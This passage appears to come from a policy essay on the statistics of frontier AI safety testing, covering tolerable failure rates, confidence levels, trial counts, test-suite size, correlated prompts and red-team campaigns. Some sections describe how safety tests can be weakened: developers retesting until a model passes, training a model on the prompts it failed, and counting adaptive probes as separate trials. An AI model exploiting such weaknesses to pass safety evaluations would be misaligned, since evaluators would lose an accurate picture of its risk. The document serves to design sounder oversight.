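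The Code accounts for this by disqualifying a model that has a materially different risk scenario or a significant rise in capability. Developers release new frontier models largely because they are more capable, so most will not qualify for the risks on which they have advanced. The shortcut suits smaller or cheaper models whose capabilities stay well within those of the reference model.

It could also help with late changes to a single model. Schall and Endrenyi point out that the tablet a drug company sells often differs from the one it used in clinical trials, so the company has to show that the two are bioequivalent. AI developers have the same problem when they alter a model during testing, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's early findings on GPT-6.2 Astra. A non-inferiority test between the two variants could justify relying on some of the earlier evidence. The developer would still have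 to retest whatever it had changed.

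## How to set a tolerable failure rate for a frontier model

Comparing a new model with an accepted one works only if somebody has already decided how much danger is acceptable. A regulator can decide this directly by choosing how much harm society would tolerate from a model each year, then calculating the failure rate that would cause that much harm. The calculation is short, but two of its inputs are hard to estimate.

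### From accepted harm to a failure rate

The regulator first specifies the harm and how often it would accept it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites laws in California and New York that define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. That definition sets the size of the harm but not an acceptable frequency, so the regulator would still have to decide whether it could accept one such event in ten years or only one in a thousand years.

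Next it estimates how many dangerous requests the model will receive in a year, and the chance that a harmful answer leads to the event. Then it divides:

tolerable failure rate = accepted events per year / (dangerous requests per year × chance that a harmful answer leads to an event)

Suppose people send a model 10,000 serious misuse requests a year, and each harmful answer has a 1% chance of leading to a damaging event. If the model answered every request, about 100 events a year would follow. A regulator that accepts one event in ten years, or 0.1 a year, divides 0.1 by 100 and gets a tolerable failure rate of 0.1%. If it accepts only one event in a thousand years, the tolerable rate is 0.001%. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a model meets the stricter limit would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

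The number of dangerous requests depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply their estimate of harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can reach through a public API. The factor is lower for restricted access and can be higher for a model whose weights anyone can download. In the example, a developer that served only vetted customers, and so received 1,000 dangerous requests a year, could meet the same limit on harm with a failure rate of 1%. Developers could estimate exposure from the logs of an earlier model, though the estimate would leave out any dangerous requests that their filters failed to recognise.

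The chance that an answer leads to harm is easier to discuss in steps. Perhaps half of harmful answers are accurate enough to use, one in ten people who get a usable answer tries to act on it, and one in five of those succeeds. Multiplying 50%, 10% and 20% gives the 1% in the example. The regulator should count only the harm that the model adds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest borrowing the legal test of whether the harm would have occurred but for the model.

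A limit for one model also has to account for the risk from other models. If ten developers each release a model that just meets the 0.1% limit, and each model receives 10,000 dangerous requests, the expected rate is one event a year instead of one in ten years. To keep the original target, the regulator would have to lower each model's limit to 0.01%.

### When people keep trying

Someone whose request the model refuses can try again. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

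1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Attempts | Chance of at least one harmful answer at a failure rate of 0.1% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

A model that refuses 999 dangerous requests in 1,000 will therefore probably help a person who makes 1,000 attempts.

The effect of repeated attempts on the tolerable failure rate depends on what the regulator counted. If the 10,000 requests a year include every repeat, the expected number of harmful answers is still 10, whoever sends them, and the limit of 0.1% stands. If the regulator instead counted 10,000 people who might each try 1,000 times, 0.1% is the most it can accept per person, and the limit per request falls to about one in a million.

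Real attempts are seldom independent. Repeating a request achieves little if the model always refuses it, whereas an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed much sooner than the formula predicts. The regulator could avoid the formula by counting a whole campaign of attempts as one trial and limiting the share of campaigns that succeed. A developer can also reduce k by suspending accounts. If it suspends an account after ten dangerous requests, the chance of success at a 0.1% failure rate is 1% per account, although a determined attacker will open more accounts.

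### How aviation and nuclear power chose their limits

US aviation guidance from 1988 set a limit of one per billion flight hours for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such event in 114,155 years of continuous flight.

The aviation target of one failure per billion hours came from accident records and some round assumptions. According to Vertical's *understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, aircraft in the 1970s had about four accidents per million hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of them. That made four accidents per 10 million hours, and regulators aimed for less than one. The last step, described by the International Federation of Airworthiness, assumes that a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could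 each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the allowance among them gives one in a billion hours for each. Sassofia (2024) describes the European reasoning, which starts from one serious accident per million hours and requires new designs to do no worse. The two accounts start from accident rates that differ by a factor of four but arrive at the same target, so the target depends on judgment as well as data.

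Even in aviation, some safety requirements don't rely on a calculated probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 guidance, exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the general analysis because too many factors affect an evacuation to calculate a probability. The agency requires specific design features or reliability tests instead. An AI regulator could do the same for harms whose probability it can't estimate, for example by requiring specific safeguards.

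Nuclear regulators took longer to choose their numbers. In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define it. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts how officials then licensed reactors for decades without calculating the risk they were accepting. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a set of limits, each with a ceiling and a stricter goal. For some of these, it compared nuclear power with coal, estimating that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours generated. It proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear power, and a goal of fewer than two.

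The final policy, in 1986, used a different comparison. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The NRC set a matching goal of 0.1% for cancer deaths. The policy was not binding, but it influenced later decisions about which safety improvements to require.

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators generally choose such limits by looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copying another industry, or weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied another industry, which may explain why many agencies limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Limits on large accidents vary far more. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the frequency regulators consider acceptable ranges from once in a million years for moving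 dangerous goods in Britain to once in 100 billion years for certain installations in Switzerland.

Some regulators deliberately set stricter limits for large accidents. The Dutch nuclear rule allows an accident that kills 10 people once in 100,000 years, but an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare, so the limit for 1,000 deaths is once in a billion years. If the damaging event in the AI example killed 1,000 people, the Dutch limit would mean a tolerable failure rate of one in 100 billion requests, far too rare for testers to observe before release. The choice of which industry to copy can therefore affect the result more than any other input to the calculation.

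Weighing costs and benefits would suit AI better in principle, since few technologies have such varied uses. Shipping regulators have tried a version of this by calculating how much benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model helped to make it.

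### Proposals for AI

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to determine thresholds for intolerable risk. In a June 2024 paper, Koessler and colleagues distinguished a *risk threshold*, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a *capability threshold*, which is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. They recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of risk were still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

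*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure. A developer states the risk it will tolerate, then finds pairs of measurable thresholds, one for what the model can do and one for how well the safeguards must work. Any two of these three quantities determine the third. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking problems needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

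Later in 2025, Murray and colleagues set out how to estimate the risk itself by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage if it does. They calculate this for attackers with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Each input is a range, so the result is too. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cybercrime. Suitable experts were so scarce that human panels estimated the effect of AI for only one type of attack, ransomware against smaller businesses. The estimates for the other types were generated with language models instead.

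The companion paper also warns against relying on average damage, because rare catastrophes may account for much of it. An average of $100 million a year could mean a hundred $1 million frauds every year or one $10 billion disaster in a century. A regulator that cares more about the disaster should limit the probability of exceeding a given loss, as Campos and colleagues do in their example.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues made one of the most complete attempts so far to set a tolerable failure rate. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and calculated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

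These figures are rough, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. The $500 billion could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose the exposure factors themselves. They also left out the help that AI gives to defenders, which matters most for phishing and other simple attacks. Those attacks account for 73% of the added harm. If better defences prevented three-quarters of that part, about $31 billion would remain, so the conclusion that harm from public access exceeds $1 billion would hold even if the estimate were far off. The $1 billion benchmark is less convincing. In California's law it describes a single incident, whereas the $68 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. A regulator worried about catastrophes would need a separate estimate for them. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to give any number for biological weapons.

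### Capability thresholds and the judgment inside them

Many people in the field would rather limit capabilities, because the probabilities of harm are so uncertain, while testers can observe whether a model completes a hacking task. In the misuse example, suppose each of the three steps between a harmful answer and an event could be half or twice as likely as estimated. The chance of harm then ranges from about 0.13% to 8%, and the tolerable failure rate from 0.8% down to about 0.013%, a 64-fold range. Errors of that size are plausible with so little data on real incidents. A company that wanted to release its model could also choose the most lenient rate in that range.

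Companies have mostly used capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found in nine of twelve company policies. Anterola and colleagues also base their proposed limit on capability rather than on their dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while the earlier models they list never did.

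To avoid relying on one noisy result, Anterola and colleagues would apply their proposed requirement only when the lower confidence bound on the completion rate is above zero. But a single success in ten attempts gives a lower bound of about 0.25%, so one success is enough. The requirement would not apply to a model with no successes in ten attempts, although its true completion rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A regulator that wanted developers to demonstrate safety would use the upper bound instead. It would also have to set a fixed computing budget, as Anterola and colleagues propose, because models complete more of the attack when they have more computing power.

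The main objection to capability thresholds is that each one contains an unstated judgment about risk. A company that adds safeguards only when its model can give novices "meaningful" help with a weapon has assumed something about how many novices would try to build one and how many would succeed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point about a framework with a threshold for "additional expected harm at severe scale", wording that Anterola and colleagues attribute to Google DeepMind. The threshold "functions as an implicit risk tolerance", but the framework never defines severe harm and scored 4% for setting a risk tolerance.

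*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that capability thresholds often neglect outside conditions, such as the number of likely attackers. As those conditions change, the same capability can become more dangerous even if the threshold stays the same. A threshold that ignores likelihood may also hold back a model that few people could misuse in practice.

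Capability thresholds can also be hard to apply. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had passed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It also said that "many models already" gave significant help if the upper threshold was read literally. The company thought this reading missed the risk it cared about and expected to revise the wording.

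A regulator still needs a risk estimate, but the uncertainty is a good reason not to let it decide a release by itself. If the regulator publishes its estimates as ranges, critics can challenge a particular input, such as how many people act on a harmful answer. The regulator can then set the failure limit near the cautious end of the range, at about 0.013% in the example, and relax it if better evidence supports doing so.

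### Who should choose

Experts can estimate the probabilities, but they have no special authority over how much harm other people should accept. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more if current trends continued. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Even if those estimates are a hundred times too high, the implied risks are far above what nuclear regulators accept for much smaller accidents. The survey can't establish whether the benefits of AI justify those risks. The NRC's history describes setting safety criteria as a "predominantly social and political task".

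Companies currently choose the tolerable failure rate for their own models, largely by default. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, note that standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much safety work each level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard. Developers know their models best, but they earn the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the harm. The experts in the survey judged AI users and other affected people most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible for acting.

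Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to make this choice for this reason, and Campos and colleagues want them to act through democratic processes. The terms in the formula can be divided between a legislature and an agency. The legislature can decide how much harm to accept, which is a question of values, and revisit that decision occasionally. The agency can estimate the number of dangerous requests and the chance that an answer leads to harm, which are questions of fact, and update those estimates with each new model using data that companies must provide. If the legislature is vague about how much harm to accept, the agency will end up deciding that too, as the NRC did 32 years after Congress asked for adequate protection.

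The affected public should have a say before the tolerable failure rate is final. The NRC consulted the public on its safety goals, and Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for panels with several kinds of stakeholder. People will find it easier to respond to "one event in ten years" than to "a failure rate of 0.1%", so a consultation should begin with how often the harm could occur. It will still leave out many people at risk, because a cyberattack planned with an American model can hit a hospital in any country.

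## How to set the confidence level and the number of trials

Once a regulator has chosen a tolerable failure rate, it must decide how sure to be that a model meets that rate. Testers usually choose 95% confidence out of habit. A regulator could instead calculate a confidence level from the harm done by releasing an unsafe model and by delaying a safe one.

### Where 95% comes from

In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested treating a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 1 time in 20. This level corresponds to about two standard deviations on a bell curve, and Fisher called it "convenient", according to the tutorial *Null hypothesis significance testing*. Physicists may use a threshold of about 1 in 3 million before they announce a discovery, according to Amrhein, Korner-Nievergelt and Roth (2017), in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*.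 Drug trials almost always limit the chance of wrongly finding that a drug works to 2.5%, according to the FDA's draft guide *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

Amrhein and colleagues want scientists to stop using fixed thresholds, because results just above and just below a threshold are almost equally strong evidence. That makes sense in research, where evidence can build up over many studies, but a regulator has to either release a model or hold it back, so it needs a threshold. *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* points out that any threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error would be, even if nobody has stated it.

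In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, the economists Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) compared the harm of approving a drug that doesn't work with the harm of rejecting one that does. They used data on deaths and disability to score the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, and gave the side effects of a useless drug a score of 0.07. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, so rejecting a drug that works would do about ten times as much harm per patient as approving one that doesn't. Under the best test for that disease, a useless drug would have a 27.9% chance of approval. For prostate cancer, which scored only 0.05 because good treatments already exist, the chance would be 1.2%. The customary 2.5% was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

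By the same reasoning, the confidence level would depend on the AI hazard and on what other models are available. If the public can already use a safe model with similar abilities, it loses little when a new one is delayed, so the regulator can be stricter.

### The loss-ratio rule

Kaur turns these costs into a rule for AI tests. The *loss ratio* is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Suppose it is 100, and let P be the probability that the model is unsafe. On average, releasing the model costs 100 × P and delaying it costs 1 × (1 − P). Releasing it is the better choice if

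P / (1 − P) ≤ 1/100

The left side is the odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator should therefore release the model only if those odds are at most 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%.

A test result changes the odds by multiplication:

odds after the test = prior odds × (chance of this result from an unsafe model / chance of this result from a safe model)

To bring the odds low enough, a clean result has to multiply them by no more than

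1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

If the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before the test, the prior odds are 1 and the multiplier has to be 0.01 or less.

To find the number of trials, Kaur compares an unsafe model, whose failure rate is p, with a safe one that fails half as often. At a failure rate of 1%, each clean trial multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, so the regulator needs

n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.99/0.995) = −4.6052 / −0.0050378 = 914.1

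or 915 trials. The same calculation gives 9,204 trials at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

An ordinary zero-failure test at 99% confidence needs 459 trials at the 1% limit. Kaur's rule needs about twice as many, 915, because the safe model in its comparison, which fails 0.5% of the time, would also rarely get through the test without a failure. This makes a clean run weaker evidence that a model is safe. The safe model has only about a 1% chance of completing 915 trials without a failure, so a regulator that required a clean run would reject nearly every model like it. If the regulator instead defined a safe model as one that fails a tenth as often as the unsafe one, 509 trials would be enough, and a safe model would pass 60% of the time.

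The rule can also be used when some trials fail. In Kaur's comparison, each failure doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and about 138 more trials without a failure halve them again. If testers continue until the odds fall to 1 to 100, a model with a failure rate of 0.5% will qualify after about 3,000 trials on average, and one with a rate of 0.1% after about 1,060. A model that fails 1% of the time has at most a 1% chance of ever qualifying.

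The loss ratio can also justify a confidence level for a conventional sampling plan. If good models nearly always pass the plan, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by roughly the consumer's risk. With even prior odds, a loss ratio of 20 justifies 95% confidence, a ratio of 100 justifies 99% and a ratio of 1,000 justifies 99.9%. A regulator that uses 95% is then treating an unsafe release as only about 20 times as bad as a delay. That ratio may be reasonable for offensive jokes, but it looks far too low for help with biological weapons.

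### Whose prior odds?

A regulator could base the prior odds on earlier models. If 2 of a developer's last 10 models had exceeded the limit, the odds would start at 2 to 8. This is only a rough guide, because ten models are a small sample and the new one may be more capable than any of them. With no useful record, the regulator could start from even odds, as Montazerhodjat and Lo did. If several earlier models had failed, it could start from worse odds. The FDA draft suggests a similar "skeptical" prior for a drug whose close relatives have failed, but notes that this has not been standard practice.

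The developer may well propose more favourable odds. It has usually tested the model for months and may know more than the regulator, but it also profits from a release. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) notes that a regulator can't count on a company to report its beliefs truthfully. It proposes offering a menu of tests at different prices, so that the company's choice reveals something about what it believes.

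The disagreement may matter less than it seems. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that its model is unsafe, and the regulator thinks the chance is 1 in 2. With a loss ratio of 100 and a 1% limit, Kaur's rule requires 330 clean trials under the developer's estimate and 915 under the regulator's. If each trial is an automated prompt, the regulator can insist on the larger number. For more expensive trials, it could follow the FDA draft, which recommends that companies justify their prior before the trial, discuss it with the agency and show how the conclusion would change under other assumptions.

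The prior odds also depend on the test, because companies choose which products to submit. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model a company that knows how good its product is, pays for each trial and earns money only if the regulator approves. In their model, an easier test attracts weaker products. If a company would earn $1 billion from a model that has a 5% chance of passing, applying is worthwhile as long as the test costs less than $50 million. A large drug trial can cost enough to discourage such a gamble, but running a few thousand prompts does not. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that companies can exploit a regulator that ignores their profit motive. An AI regulator could discourage weak applications by charging a fee or imposing a waiting period after a failure.

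### Trial counts for the two misuse limits

In the misuse example, accepting one damaging event in ten years gave a tolerable failure rate of 0.1%, and accepting one in a thousand years gave 0.001%. A zero-failure test would need these numbers of trials:

| Confidence level | Trials at a limit of 0.1% | Trials at a limit of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,302 | 230,258 |
| 95% | 2,995 | 299,572 |
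| 99% | 4,603 | 460,515 |

Raising confidence from 90% to 99% doubles the number of trials, while moving from the looser limit of 0.1% to the stricter one multiplies it by 100. At the 0.1% limit, even 99.99% confidence takes only 9,206 trials, a small fraction of what the stricter limit requires at 90%. A regulator that can run the 3,000 automated prompts needed for 95% confidence can probably run the 4,603 needed for 99%, so it has little reason to settle for 95%. The stricter limit is much harder to test, because even 90% confidence requires more than the 100,000 trials that Kaur uses as a practical ceiling.

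A higher confidence level makes a zero-failure test harder for good models to pass. At the 0.1% limit, a model with a failure rate of 0.01% passes 74% of the time at 95% confidence and 63% of the time at 99%. The regulator can keep 99% confidence and let that model pass about 95% of the time by running about 8,400 trials and allowing up to two failures.

### What public test suites can support

Kaur compared these requirements with eight widely used test suites, treating each prompt as an independent trial. For five of these suites, the table shows the chance that a model with a given failure rate would have no failures. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification.

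| Suite | Prompts | Failure rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | Less than 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

Seven of the eight suites have enough prompts to support a 1% limit at 95% confidence, and none has enough for 0.1%. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks have some value, because they can rule out common failures, though not rare ones.

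The audit is mainly about the size of test suites. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A perfect score on either would not show that a model refuses dangerous requests, however many prompts the suite contained. Kaur acknowledges that putting such different suites on one scale is a simplification.

The suites are worse at comparing models. Kaur calculated each suite's power to detect a drop in failure rate from 1% in an old model to 0.5% in a new one. It ranged from 14.9% for XSTest to 59.3% for SafetyBench, and was 22.6% for AdvBench. Reaching 80% power would take nearly 3,700 prompts for each model. The same figures apply in reverse, so a comparison on AdvBench would miss a rise from 0.5% to 1% about three times in four.

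Tests of dangerous capabilities have a similar weakness. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out when evaluators can conclude that a model's success rate is below a safety threshold. They applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of an absent capability had too little statistical power for the policy claims they were used to support.

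Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt Wald's sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. It can't shorten a zero-failure test, which already uses the fewest trials that could justify a pass, so it is most useful for plans that allow some failures.

Testers who check their results during a test need a method designed for repeated checks. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports a simulation in which six equally good models answered 2,000 questions while an analyst checked the ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly ranked the models in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for a method designed for repeated checks.

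### Testing for several hazards

A frontier model may need separate tests for biological weapons, hacking and other hazards. If a regulator runs ten independent tests at 95% confidence on a model that is exactly at the limit for every hazard, the chance that at least one test wrongly clears it is about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 5% allowance by the number of tests, so each test gets 0.5%. At a 1% limit, each test would then need 528 clean trials instead of 299. The *Simes* correction ranks the results and compares them with a series of thresholds. It is usually less demanding, but it relies on assumptions about how the tests are related.

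The regulator does not need to correct for multiple tests if a model must pass all ten before release. A model that is unsafe in even one respect has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that hazard, so its chance of being wrongly released is also at most 5%. A correction is necessary if each result has its own consequence, for example if a developer may remove biological safeguards after its model passes the biological test alone.

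Requiring ten passes is harder on developers. If a good model has a 95% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only a 60% chance of passing all ten. To restore a 95% chance overall, the regulator would have to design each test so that a good model passes it about 99.5% of the time. That means running longer tests that allow some failures.

### Retesting until a model passes

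Developers can also get past a test by repeating it on new versions of a model. The public's risk grows with each new version, as it does when a company tests several variants at once. If 20 versions are all exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes at 95% confidence. A developer could do this without dishonest intent, by making a small change after each failure and believing that it had helped.

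Drug regulators call this problem "testing into compliance". Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *FDA's new guidance for industry* (2007) links the FDA's concern about it to the 1993 court case *USA v Barr Laboratories*. The FDA now has a separate guide for factories whose products fail, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). Before retesting a model that failed, an AI developer could likewise have to explain why the model failed and what the developer changed.

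Registering the test in advance would make repeated attempts visible. The developer would file the exact version, prompt source, number of trials, grading method and pass mark, and the regulator would publish every result. Registration would also stop the developer from changing the pass mark later. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) argues that adjusting thresholds after seeing the outcome can make a safety system look more effective than it is.

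Registration alone doesn't reduce the chance that a bad version eventually passes. The regulator could reduce it by dividing its 5% allowance among the attempts, giving 2.5% to the first version, 1.25% to the second and half the previous share to each later one. The total would stay below 5% however many versions the developer submitted. At a 1% limit, the first version would need 368 clean trials, the second 437 and the third 505, with about 69 more for each further attempt. These extra trials are a mild penalty for a developer that has fixed a real problem. If the trials are expensive, capping the number of attempts may be simpler.

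Each attempt also needs new prompts. A developer that has seen the prompts its model failed can train the model to refuse those requests, and a retest with the same prompts would mostly measure whether that training worked. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* warns that developers have a strong incentive to optimise for a benchmark once their regulatory standing depends on it. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test prompts under controlled access.

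### What trials cost

The loss-ratio rule gives a minimum number of trials, but running more is often worthwhile. Suppose the limit is 1%, the loss ratio is 100, the prior odds are even and a safe model never fails. After 459 clean prompts, the probability that the model is unsafe is just under 1%, so releasing it becomes slightly better than delaying it. Another 100 prompts would expose an unsafe model 63% of the time, and the harm they would prevent is worth about 60% of the cost of the delay. If a delay would cost the public $100 million, those prompts are worth about $60 million. Running them would almost certainly cost far less, so the regulator should continue testing.

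Grading answers can cost more than generating them if people have to do the grading. Developers often use another AI model as a judge and correct its mistakes with a smaller sample of human grades. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a finding by Dorner and colleagues that this reduces the number of human grades needed by at most half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This could often be the case when the model under test is one of the best available.

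A campaign by human experts costs much more than a prompt but can provide much more evidence. Kaur describes a campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the experts fail, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction with prompts would take about 4,400 clean ones at a 0.1% limit. Three unsuccessful campaigns would meet the standard that requires 9,204 prompts, so campaigns are the better choice if each costs less than about 3,000 prompts.

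Kaur invented those success rates to illustrate the calculation. If the experts would also succeed 85% of the time against a safe model, the regulator would need twelve unsuccessful campaigns. Before relying on a few campaigns, the regulator should therefore have the same experts attack a model known to be dangerous and one it already accepts, to measure how much their success rate differs between the two.

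The confidence level matters more when trials are expensive. To show that fewer than 10% of campaigns would succeed, a zero-failure test needs 22 campaigns at 90% confidence, 29 at 95% and 44 at 99%. A regulator could reasonably require 99% confidence for automated prompts and accept 90% for campaigns, if it published the reason for the difference.

Human uplift trials can be slower still. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that developers can't run evaluations constantly. A two-month study delays the release of a safe model by two months. Montazerhodjat and Lo include the cost of delay in their drug calculations, where each extra patient per group adds 0.004% of the total cost of rejecting a drug that works, so 1,000 patients per group add 4%. An AI developer could shorten the wait by starting the uplift study on an early version, then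 using cheaper tests to check that the final version is no more capable.

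## When test trials do not represent deployment

The trial counts for a zero-failure test are correct only if the trials are independent, the test prompts resemble real requests, the model behaves after release as it did in the test, and the grader recognises every harmful answer. Real tests fall short on all four conditions. Extra trials can make up for some of these faults, but others would bias the result no matter how many trials testers ran.

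### Prompts from the same template

Testers often write one template and fill it in many ways, for example by asking about 25 different poisons in the same words. A model that refuses one of these prompts will probably refuse the rest, so the later prompts add less information than the first. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the correlated trials actually run. Testers can estimate it by dividing the number of prompts by the *design effect*:

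design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

The formula comes from adding variances. If each result has variance v, the sum of m independent results has variance mv. A correlation of ρ between results adds ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which brings the total to mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

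In an example from Kaur, each template produces 25 prompts and the correlation within a template is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. The table applies the same correlation to a test with 120 templates.

| Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 632 |
| 25 | 3,000 | 882 |
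| 100 | 12,000 | 1,101 |

The effective sample can't exceed 120/0.1, or 1,200, however many prompts testers generate from these templates. To get a larger one, they have to write new templates.

If 3,000 independent prompts produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. With an effective sample of 882, the bound rises to 0.34%. This correction is rough because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate. Under that model, the bound for the same 120 templates is about 0.2%, twice the bound for independent prompts.

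Testers can't estimate the correlation ρ from a test with no failures, because all the results are the same. They have to estimate it from the results of a model that failed some of the prompts, such as an older model, or assume a cautiously high value.

Several answers to one prompt are also correlated. Kaur notes that about half of the sampled responses to one of the failed prompts in Anthropic's test of Claude 2 were affected. Five answers to each prompt therefore provide much less information than one answer each to five times as many prompts.

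### Why a hundred probes can be one trial

When an expert adapts each probe to the last reply, the hundredth probe depends on the previous 99 and may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Such probes can't be treated as separate trials in the binomial formula, so the whole campaign counts as one trial.

The upper bound on the success rate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Suppose ten experts each send 100 probes and none succeeds. If all 1,000 probes count as independent trials, the bound is 0.3% at 95% confidence. If each expert's 100 probes count as one campaign, there are only ten trials, and up to 26% of such campaigns could succeed at the same confidence level. A single unsuccessful campaign gives a bound of 95%, which is almost no information unless the testers know how often the same method works on a dangerous model.

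Ten campaigns count as ten trials only if each starts afresh, with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur thinks the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse these calculations in its own favour is to count probes as trials.

### A fixed benchmark and the questions it stands for

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on the questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy on a wider population of similar questions.

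Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and always gets the other 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval for generalized accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%, and repeating the same questions wouldn't narrow it.

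NIST found that tasks differ in how much scores vary between questions and between repeated answers to the same question. Several models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument was logically valid. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their scores varied more between questions. Repeating questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task.

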